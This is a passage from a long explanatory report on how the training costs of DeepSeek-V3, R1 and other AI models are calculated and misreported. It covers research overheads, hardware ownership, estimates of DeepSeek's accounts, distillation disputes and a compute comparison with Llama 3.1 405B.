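Adding research to the cost of a model can also mislead, because most research serves more than one model. For example, Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different makes of chip at several cloud providers. Forlini reports that this took "years of significant investment". The software helps Anthropic train and run all its models, so charging the whole cost to one would make that model look far too expensive and the rest too cheap.

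Suppose a company spends $60 million on research and then trains three models, with final runs of $5 million, $10 million and $15 million. The cost of the smallest model depends on how the company divides the research:

| Research charged to the smallest model | Cost of the smallest model |
|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| A share in proportion to its final run | $15 million |
| An equal third | $25 million |
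| All of it | $65 million |

If the full $60 million of research were counted in each model's cost, the three models would appear to cost $210 million, although the company spent $90 million. If the research were left out of every model's cost, the total would be only $30 million.

The right figure from this table depends on the decision. If the company has finished the research and is deciding whether to train the smallest model as well, the extra cost is $5 million. A newcomer who wants only that model and can copy nothing might need close to $65 million, minus the cost of any research that helped only the other two. The two ways of sharing the research cost help divide up a budget, but neither measures what anyone would save by dropping a model.

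Denain and Wu avoid this problem by comparing all of a company's development compute with all of its final runs. The problem returns when someone applies their percentages to a single model. The illustrative range of $25 million to $58 million for V3 assumes that research costs are proportional to the cost of the final run, as does the $15 million figure in the table. The range would be too high if V3 mostly reused methods that DeepSeek had developed for earlier models, and too low if V3 needed an unusual amount of new work.

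Dividing the cost is even harder when models help produce one another. Epoch AI asks whether the training compute of a small model should include that of a larger model that wrote some of its training data. DeepSeek's R1 builds on V3, and V3 learned part of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, so including each model's cost in the other's would count some of the same computing twice. DeepSeek could avoid this by giving one total for both models, but V3 would then have no separate development cost.

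## Owned hardware and DeepSeek's total spending

DeepSeek priced V3's final run as if it had rented the chips, but it runs most of its own data centres. An owner could calculate a lower cost for the same run by counting only two months' use of the machines, or a cost many times higher by counting their full purchase price.

### Three prices for one run

V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours equal 2,048 chips running for just under 57 days. The table shows the cost of that work calculated in the three usual ways, assuming that a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and lasts four years.

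| Method | Calculation | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price | 2,788,000 hours at $2 | $5.6 million | What would it cost to repeat the run on rented chips? |
| Amortised cost | 57 days of a four-year life | $3.2 million, before power and staff | How much of its hardware did the owner use up? |
| Purchase price | 2,048 chips at $40,000 | $82 million | How much must a company that cannot rent spend before it starts? |

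DeepSeek has not published what it paid for its servers, so the $40,000 per chip is an assumption. Press's hardware price of $10,000 per chip per year adds up to the same amount over four years. The hardware totals that Patel and colleagues give for DeepSeek average about $32,000 per chip, but they probably include many H20s, which are cheaper. At $32,000, the purchase price would be $66 million and the amortised cost $2.5 million.

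The chips' working life affects the cost about as much as their price does. If they last three years instead of four, the amortised cost rises to $4.2 million, and if they last five it falls to $2.5 million. An owner also pays for idle time. If the chips last four years but work only 80% of the time, and the owner spreads their price over the working hours, the run costs $4.0 million. Electricity adds about $0.3 million if each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $1.3 million below the rental figure, which also covers other expenses, so the two methods agree fairly well.

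In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues applied the amortised method to many well-known models and estimated that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they put the purchase price of the hardware at about $800 million and the amortised cost of the final run, including energy, at about $40 million. The purchase price was about 20 times the amortised cost, compared with 26 times for V3 in the table, so a gap of this size is not unusual.

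They assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve in computation per dollar, rather than by an equal amount each year over a fixed life. The loss in dollars is therefore largest when the chip is new. If V3's chips lost 30% of their remaining value each year, the run would have cost $4.4 million on new chips and $3.1 million on year-old chips.

Cottier and colleagues also broke down the cost of developing a few models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra:

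| Item | Share of development cost |
|---|---|
| Research staff, including share-based pay | 29–49% |
| AI chips | 23–32% |
| Other server parts | 15–22% |
| Connections between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The other server parts and the networking together cost about as much as the chips. Multiplying the price of a bare chip by 2,048, the number in V3's cluster, therefore greatly underestimates what the cluster would cost to buy. Energy is a small expense, and staff may cost more than the chips.

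These percentages can't be applied directly to V3's $3.2 million, because they cover a model's development, not just its final run. But DeepSeek's payroll must have been large compared with that sum. Patel and colleagues put its workforce at about 150 in January 2025. At an average of only $100,000 per employee a year, the company would have spent $15 million a year on staff. Patel and colleagues also report that it allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

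### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the hardware

Patel and colleagues published the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware in January 2025, a month after V3's release. They believed that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies kept them at several sites. Patel and colleagues put total capital expenditure on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

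Patel and colleagues do not say how many H20s DeepSeek had. Subtracting the other chips from their total leaves 30,000, though some of those may still have been on order. The number of H20s greatly affects estimates of DeepSeek's computing power, because an H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of what an H100 or H800 can do. With 30,000 H20s, the whole pool would have the arithmetic power of roughly 24,500 H100s. Patel and colleagues object to reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.

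DeepSeek's V3 paper confirms only the 2,048 H800s in the training cluster, about 4% of the estimated pool. Patel and colleagues mention DeepSeek job advertisements offering unrestricted access to tens of thousands of GPUs. The advertisements are good evidence that the pool is large, but they show little about its exact size or composition. Any such number would have included the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, which are from an older generation than Hopper.

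SemiAnalysis inferred the rest. Patel and colleagues refer readers to its Accelerator Model, a separate analysis, for details. They also argue that DeepSeek left the amount of computing used for R1 out of its paper because the number would have revealed how many chips it had. The omission is weak evidence, since companies leave out such figures for many reasons.

Patel and colleagues were more certain about a smaller sum. They wrote that they were "confident" DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but presented the $1.6 billion as a result of their analysis. The larger total is consistent with their chip counts. If the 20,000 H100s and H800s cost $40,000 each, they would total $800 million. The other $800 million would buy 30,000 H20s at about $27,000 each, and a weaker chip should have a lower price.

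Patel and colleagues give the $944 million operating cost without stating what period it covers. It is unlikely to be a yearly cost. Across 50,000 chips, $944 million a year would come to $2.15 per chip-hour, before counting the price of the hardware. That is already more than the $2 rent DeepSeek assumed, which has to cover both hardware and running costs, so the company would have done better to rent at that price. Spread over four years, the operating cost would be a more believable 54 cents per chip-hour.

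### How the estimate became "400 times higher"

Within days, some news sites were comparing the hardware estimate with the cost of V3's final run. In *AI Markets Were Deceived To Believe In DeepSeek’s Low Training Costs*, on the technology site Wccftech, Zuhair added that the costs were "400 Times Higher Than The Reported Figure". The article does not show the calculation, but the number probably comes from adding the $1.6 billion and the $944 million, which together are 424 times the rounded figure of $6 million that Patel and colleagues used.

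Many readers had mistaken the cost of one training run for the cost of building an AI company's technology. The new headline wrongly presented the cost of two companies' hardware as the cost of one run. DeepSeek used about 4% of the estimated hardware pool for V3's final run, for less than two months. High-Flyer needed some of the pool for trading. DeepSeek cannot have used any H20s still on order in January 2025 to train a model released in December 2024.

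To compare the two figures fairly, one has to charge the run only for the chip time it used. Over four years, 50,000 chips provide about 1.75 billion GPU-hours, and V3's final run took 0.16% of them:

2.788 million ÷ 1,753 million ≈ 0.16%

0.16% × ($1,600 million + $944 million) ≈ $4 million

If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right and its operating cost covers four years, the final run's share is about $4 million, less than the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported. That share rises to about $4.7 million if an H800 cost $40,000, which is more than the average chip in the pool cost. The hardware estimate therefore gives no reason to think DeepSeek understated the cost of the final run.

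The same method would make almost any developer look dishonest. Using the estimates by Cottier and colleagues, a reporter could have written a headline saying that GPT-4 cost 20 times more than its training run. The gap is wider for DeepSeek mainly because the comparison included chips not used in V3's final run.

Zuhair also attributed the $5 million to R1, although DeepSeek had reported it for V3, and described the affair as deception. Later in the article, Zuhair concedes that the figure was probably the cost of the final model's training run. DeepSeek had said in its paper that the figure covered only that run. Rough ratios from other companies suggest that the total including research would be about 4 to 10 times the reported figure, not 400 times.

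### The accounts reported in 2026

In August 2026, The Information published figures for DeepSeek's revenue and spending. *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* attributes the revenue figure to two unnamed people with knowledge of the company's finances. 智东西 reports the other figures, citing The Information, and adds that DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment.

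| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($130 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |

The dollar amounts for 2026 use 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by The Information's conversion in August of that year. The 2025 amounts use 7.2, roughly that year's average. At the August 2026 rate, 2025 infrastructure spending would be $179 million, so the choice of rate changes the figures by only about 7%.

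Chinese outlets differ on where some of the numbers came from. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, credits the net losses to Bloomberg. A summary above 黄's article mistakenly puts the 11 billion yuan in 2025, while the article itself gives 2026. The summary's date would make DeepSeek's 2025 spending nine times what The Information reported.

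DeepSeek's loss of 715 million yuan is much smaller than the gap between the 11 billion it spent on infrastructure and the 475 million it earned. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026), warns that the loss cannot be calculated from revenue and infrastructure spending, because they are different kinds of figure. When a company buys a server, its accountants use the amortised-cost method and subtract only part of the price from each year's profit. They treat prepaid rent similarly.

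The reported figures give a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek deferred in this way. If revenue was its only large source of income, its expenses from January to July 2026 totaled about 1.19 billion yuan, the sum of its revenue and its loss. At least 9.8 billion of the 11 billion yuan had therefore not yet been counted as expenses. Most of that must have gone on equipment or on computing that DeepSeek had paid for but not yet used. These costs will lower its profits in later years.

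智东西 also reports a gross margin of 44.6%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The direct costs were thus about 263 million yuan ($39 million), and the remaining expenses were about 930 million yuan ($138 million). Those remaining expenses include research, staff and administration, along with any hardware costs the accountants charged to them. They are not DeepSeek's full development spending for the period, since the company may have paid for much of the computing years earlier or spread its cost over later years.

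DeepSeek's revenue was also rising quickly. By September it had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, partly because the company had raised its prices, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about $83 million a month, more than DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year.

### Do the accounts contradict SemiAnalysis?

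DeepSeek reportedly spent $1.64 billion in seven months of 2026, which is close to SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion figure only by coincidence. SemiAnalysis counted servers that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had acquired or ordered by January 2025, while the later figure includes rent and covers spending that began a year after V3's release.

The 2025 figures are a better test of the estimate. If DeepSeek had owned $1.6 billion of servers and written them off evenly over four years, its accounts would have shown $400 million of depreciation a year. Operating costs of $944 million over the same four years would have added $236 million a year. But DeepSeek's reported loss and revenue for 2025 imply total expenses of only about $136 million, including salaries. Its own accounts therefore cannot have included the full cost of the pool that SemiAnalysis described.

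Much of the hardware may instead be in the accounts of High-Flyer, DeepSeek's only funder until 2026. DeepSeek could then have used the machines for little or no rent, and its reported spending would leave out most of what its computing cost. Alternatively, the pool of GPUs may have been smaller than SemiAnalysis thought, or many of the H20s may never have arrived. The reported figures fit either explanation.

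They do limit how much hardware DeepSeek itself could have owned. Even if the whole $136 million had been depreciation on servers written off over four years, those servers would have cost about $550 million. Some of the money went on salaries and electricity, so they probably cost well below that, unless DeepSeek wrote them off more slowly. Patel and colleagues' safer claim of more than $500 million could still be right, but probably only if it includes hardware that High-Flyer owned.

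None of this changes the cost of V3's final run, which DeepSeek finished before 2025. The figures also come from unnamed people, and nobody has published the accounts behind them. A different definition of infrastructure, or a large source of other income, could invalidate calculations that combine these figures.

### A prospectus could settle some of this

DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, which would require it to publish audited accounts. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, which cites foreign press reports, the company aimed in July 2026 to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the reports were ready. In September, 华尔街见闻's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* reported that the investment bank CITIC Securities was already examining the company. The two had not yet signed an agreement for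 the formal preparation that Chinese rules require before a listing.

The plans seem to have moved forward since. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites an October Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing in early 2027. But as of late November 2026, no prospectus or audited accounts had appeared. DeepSeek had not even published the amount of its latest funding round, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) relied on company registration records to identify the investors.

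A DeepSeek prospectus would probably not give the cost of training V3. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange issued guidance for AI developers that want to list before they make a profit. According to 钛媒体, these companies must disclose information including their number of users, how often customers call their models, and how the models rank in downloads and tests. Its account does not mention the cost of training individual models.

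Chinese prospectuses normally cover the last three full years, so one filed by DeepSeek in late 2026 or early 2027 would include 2024, when the company trained V3. Investors would see what it spent on research and staff that year, and how much equipment it owned. If DeepSeek also separated research computing from the cost of serving users, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, outsiders could compare V3's final run with DeepSeek's own development compute instead of relying on ratios from other companies.

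A Chinese prospectus must also disclose transactions with related companies, and this may be its most useful section. If High-Flyer bought the chips and DeepSeek paid to use them, the payments should appear there. If DeepSeek used them for free, its audited spending for 2024 could be far below the real cost of its work, and an outsider would also need High-Flyer's accounts to estimate that cost.

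## How the figure was repeated, and other very low cost claims

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the $5.576 million figure and stated what it did not cover. The figure became famous a month later, in late January 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 and US technology shares had fallen. By then many writers had left out the sentence about excluded research, presented the cost of a final training run as the cost of building a model, and attributed the figure to R1 instead of V3.

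### January to August 2025

One sentence in Fortune on 27 January 2025 contained all three changes. In *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) wrote that the company said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million. Both figures were for V3. DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1, and a later Reuters story on CTV News confirms that the January version of the R1 paper did not include one. McKenna did quote the exclusion, but only further down the article.

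The mistake was easy to make because R1 was the model people were talking about that week, it builds on V3, and only V3's cost was available.

Research papers repeated the figure too. In February, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) correctly gave it as V3's cost, but called it 1/50th of what comparable models cost and did not mention there that it excluded research. In March, *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on using language models to write long texts, included a sample report that put R1's training cost at $5.58 million and called this a fraction of the "development investment" in GPT-4. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey from August, attributed V3's GPU-hours to V3-0324, an updated version that DeepSeek released three months after publishing the count.

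Estimates of OpenAI's costs varied as well. McKenna's article put DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on its reasoning model o1, which implies $120 million to $200 million for o1. The February paper's ratio of 1/50th implies $280 million. The March sample report used "$100+ million" for GPT-4, and the August survey used about $100 million for GPT-4o. The $100 million figure probably goes back to 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "foundational model training" had cost much more than that. He can't have been describing GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. OpenAI had not published a cost breakdown for any of these models, so nobody could tell whether the ratios compared the same kinds of costs.

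### The first corrections

Gavin Baker, who manages investments at the Boston hedge fund Atreides Management, corrected the figure on X the day McKenna's article appeared. He quoted DeepSeek's statement of what the figure excluded and argued that a developer could produce a model like R1 with a $6 million run only if it had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. The statement is from DeepSeek's paper, but the "hundreds of millions" was Baker's own estimate. It is far above the $25 million to $58 million estimated for V3's development compute from other companies' ratios, though it might be right for all of DeepSeek's research and hardware. Baker also thought the training figure mattered less than the price of using R1, which was 93% below o1's.

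Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the cost claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He thought DeepSeek had given only the cost of the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*).

Both had a commercial interest. A hedge fund makes or loses money on share prices, and stories about cheap Chinese AI were moving them. Hassabis runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, and its parent company, Alphabet, had announced plans the week before for $75 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. Those plans would be hard to defend if $6 million could pay for everything needed to build a leading model. But anyone could check their main point in DeepSeek's paper. Their interests are a better reason to doubt claims that outsiders could not check, such as Hassabis's statement, for which he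 gave no figures, that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek for its cost.

Patel and colleagues also published a correction in January, for a firm that sells research on the chip industry. They described the $6 million as the GPU cost of pre-training alone. That is slightly wrong, but pre-training accounts for nearly all of the total.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing its GPU-hours, the rental price it assumed and the main costs it left out before anyone complained. Its critics relied on that disclosure, and it never claimed to have built R1 for $6 million. But it also promoted the low total and left the caveat out of the abstract, so it was partly to blame for how people read the number.

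### Errors in 2026

More than a year later, in April 2026, Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026), on the release of V4, still said that DeepSeek had "disclosed that R1 was built for under $6 million". By then DeepSeek had published a separate figure for R1.

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) contains the opposite mistake. The paper presents an AI fact-checker that searches the web for evidence about statements in AI-written reports. One example statement is that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The fact-checker correctly marked it wrong, because 2,788 million hours is a thousand times too many. But it also wrongly described the dollar figure as a "community-derived estimate" that the V3 paper did not explicitly report.

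In fact, the dollar total is in the paper's introduction. The fact-checker had quoted only the abstract and taken the dollar total from a Medium blog post. In their final review, Wang and colleagues upheld the verdict because of the error in the hours and did not comment on the false explanation.

### R1's own $294,000

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of its R1 paper. The cost in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the same assumed rent of $2 an hour as the cost for V3.

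| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek trained it on 512 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number for about 80. The count for R1 is a little broader than V3's because it includes R1-Zero and the computing used to create examples.

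Both models started from V3-Base, which is V3 before post-training. The $294,000 is therefore the cost of turning an existing model into a reasoning model. Someone starting from scratch would also have to pay for V3's pre-training and context extension, which cost $5.566 million at the same GPU rental rate. The total would be about $5.86 million.

So "under $6 million" turned out to be about right for the final runs behind R1, though nobody outside DeepSeek could have known that in January. It was still wrong as the cost of building the model. Guo and colleagues mention preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, a comparison of two reinforcement-learning methods on a smaller model, and staff who labelled data. The breakdown of the $294,000 lists none of these.

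Some of the coverage repeated the mistakes of January. Reuters explained the $294,000 figure as the cost of 80 hours of training on 512 chips, but that work accounts for only $82,000 of it. Reuters also compared the total with Altman's $100 million, as did Jacobs in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. This compares the last stage of R1's training with the whole training of an OpenAI model.

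The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000. The article itself correctly explains that this comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also notes that V3's cost was separate.

### Other low figures

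Several other developers, or people writing about them, have reported costs that seem impossibly low. These figures also mostly cover one stage of work on an existing model.

| Model | Cost | What the figure covers | Starting model | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | under $50 | 26 minutes of tuning on 16 H100s | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini wrote the worked answers |
| Sky-T1 | under $450 | 19 hours of tuning on 8 H100s | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini reformatted them |
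| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s | MiniMax-Text-01 | Models graded answers to open-ended questions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million, unofficial | unclear | Kimi K2 | Models rewrote some of the base model's training text |

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutes, made s1 by tuning a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked answers. They had Google's Gemini write answers to about 59,000 questions, then chose the 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The tuning took about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour, so "under $50" is true of that run. TechSpot noted that the chips cost around $25,000 each to buy, or $400,000 for all 16.

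SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) presented this as the cost of developing the model. The $50 excludes the cost of choosing the questions, which involved running two Qwen models on them and using Anthropic's Claude to grade the results. It also excludes the cost of training comparison versions on other selections, including all 59,000 questions.

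Before tuning, the model solved 26.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. The tuned version, s1, solved 56.7%. Part of the gain came from adding the word "Wait" when s1 was about to stop, which made it reason for longer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 44.6%. Gizmodo called s1 a direct competitor to o1, but o1 scored 74.4%, and s1 was well behind even o1-preview on a test of graduate-level science.

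Sky-T1 used the same method. NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a post by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, describes tuning the same Qwen model on 17,000 examples. The team had another Alibaba model, QwQ, write answers and threw away the incorrect ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then put the rest into a consistent format. The $450 is the rent for 152 GPU-hours, at about $3 an hour. It leaves out the cost of earlier attempts with smaller models, and of a version whose AIME score dropped from 43.3% to 36.7% when the team added programming examples.

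MiniMax's figure covers only one stage of a much larger project. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives $534,700 as the rental cost of the model's reinforcement learning, or $2.07 per GPU-hour. Before that stage, MiniMax had trained its existing Text-01 model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then tuned it on examples of long reasoning. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the extra pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's speed and $2 an hour, that would cost about $3.3 million, six times the advertised figure, excluding the cost of training Text-01 itself.

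The price also excludes experiments needed for the reinforcement learning. At first the model's scores did not improve, because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them used slightly different numerical precision. MiniMax also found that the usual training method discarded rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The company developed a new method to keep these words and compared it with two others on a Qwen model. MiniMax spent $141 million on development compute in the year to September 2025. The $534,700 run was about 0.4% of that, although much of the rest went on other models.

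CNBC reported in November 2025, citing an unnamed source, that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cost $4.6 million to train. A few days later, Moonshot staff answering questions on Reddit said that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

Moonshot had already published enough about the base model, Kimi K2, for a rough check. K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At V3's training speed and the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, that pre-training would cost about $4.8 million. The reported $4.6 million is therefore plausible for K2's pre-training alone, but not for the reasoning training that followed as well. If the figure covers only the reasoning training, the base model is a separate expense, as it is for R1.

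### Who pays for distillation

The s1 and Sky-T1 teams saved money through distillation. Alibaba had paid to pre-train the model they started from, and Google or Alibaba had paid to develop the model that wrote the answers they trained it on. To get those answers, the two teams paid at most the cost of generating them, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a model that can write them.

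The $50 figure is a reasonable estimate, but it covers only the chip time needed to teach reasoning to a good model using training examples written by a better one. It leaves out the cost of producing the better model, which someone has to pay first, even if thousands of people then use its answers cheaply.

DeepSeek has been on both sides of this arrangement. It tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, many of them written with R1, and released the tuned models for anyone to download. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on the AIME, well above s1, after training on 800 times as many examples. Jacobs mentions DeepSeek's use of Meta's Llama when describing the accusations against the company, but Llama was the model being taught, so this is not evidence that DeepSeek copied Llama's answers.

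When a company distils its own models, it still pays the whole cost, though the figure for the new model may not include the cost of the model it learned from. V3, which learned from an R1-series model, is an example. When a company distils another company's model, much of the cost never appears in its own accounts. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so distillation has led to accusations as well as an accounting problem.

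### The accusations against DeepSeek and others

In early 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data for distillation. Baker claimed DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. Hassabis said DeepSeek seemed to have relied on some Western models, but gave no details.

In exchanges with Nature's referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues write that the pre-training text for V3-Base came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they did not deliberately add synthetic data. But they acknowledge that some of those pages contained "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

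The dates make part of Baker's claim unlikely. V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview that September, so the base model cannot have picked up o1's answers from the web, though it could have picked up GPT-4o's. DeepSeek could still have used o1 later, in post-training.

Some people took V3's own answers as evidence that DeepSeek had trained it on output from OpenAI's models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) records answers stating that OpenAI had created V3 and that GPT-4 powered it. Training on OpenAI output would explain these answers, but so would training on many web pages that contained similar chatbot introductions. For the same reason, Denain and Wu give little weight to similar evidence about a Z.ai model whose answers often identified it as Claude.

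Outside researchers found DeepSeek's denial credible but could not confirm it, because the company has not published its training data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that reinforcement learning was probably enough without them. That undermines the claim that DeepSeek must have copied, although a company might still copy to save time.

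Anthropic later made a more specific accusation against three Chinese companies. Denain and Wu report its claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. If every exchange had become a training example, MiniMax would have had about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. But Anthropic can count only the requests it received. It cannot tell from that count how many of the answers MiniMax used for training, or for which models.

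Denain and Wu note that copying on this scale would be consistent with MiniMax using a relatively large share of its development compute for final runs, since the company would have needed fewer experiments of its own. They consider this weak evidence, though.

The number of GPU-hours in V3's final run is the same whether or not DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's answers. If it did, a developer without access to such answers might have to spend more to get the same result, but there is too little public evidence to estimate how much more.

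## How much cheaper DeepSeek-V3 was

Measuring how much DeepSeek saved requires another model whose developer counted roughly the same thing. The best candidate is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, five months before V3. Meta published the number of GPU-hours it used and put the model online for anyone to test. In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek.

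### V3 and Llama 3.1

Meta's table of training times, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's product page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The table's total of 39.3 million also includes two smaller models, so using it would wrongly raise the ratio to 14. The size of the run comes from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
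|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million | 11.1 |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 342 trillion | 1.0 |

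The last row is operations divided by GPU-hours. Each chip did about the same amount of work per hour at both companies, so nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the number of operations. V3 needed fewer operations mainly because it uses fewer parameters for each token.

DeepSeek's engineering still mattered, because a mixture of experts is harder to run at full speed than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained a dense model with 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek needed 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling to match Meta's speed on chips with slower connections. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, training would have taken roughly twice as long if V3's chips had communicated and calculated in turn rather than at the same time, and the ratio would have been between 5 and 6.

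The two companies may have counted their hours slightly differently. According to Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, Meta's chips ran at 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, well above the average of 342 trillion over all the reported hours. Meta's total therefore probably includes some hours of interruptions or slower work, whereas DeepSeek seems to have calculated its hours from a steady speed. At a steady 400 trillion operations per second, Llama's pre-training would have taken 26.4 million hours, just under 10 times as many as V3's.

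### Was V3 as good?

Fewer operations are a saving only if the resulting model is equally good. The fairest test compares the two models before post-training, because V3's post-training drew on an R1-series model whose computing time is not included in the 2.788 million hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results from DeepSeek's tests of both base models under the same conditions. V3 scored 61.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.0% for Llama, and 87.1% against 84.4% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Llama did better on two reading-comprehension tests, by about five and seven points. It was also about 1% better at predicting varied text, which is what pre-training directly trains a model to do.

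The finished models give a similar picture. These are also DeepSeek's own results, as percentages:

| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
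| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |

Developers can choose tests that favor their own models, but outsiders also rated V3 highly. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that V3 reached the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. It also describes a week of using V3 daily, and calls the model very capable but less enjoyable than Claude. V3 was probably at least as good as Llama overall. The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is mixed, with V3 far ahead in mathematics but clearly behind in repairing software.

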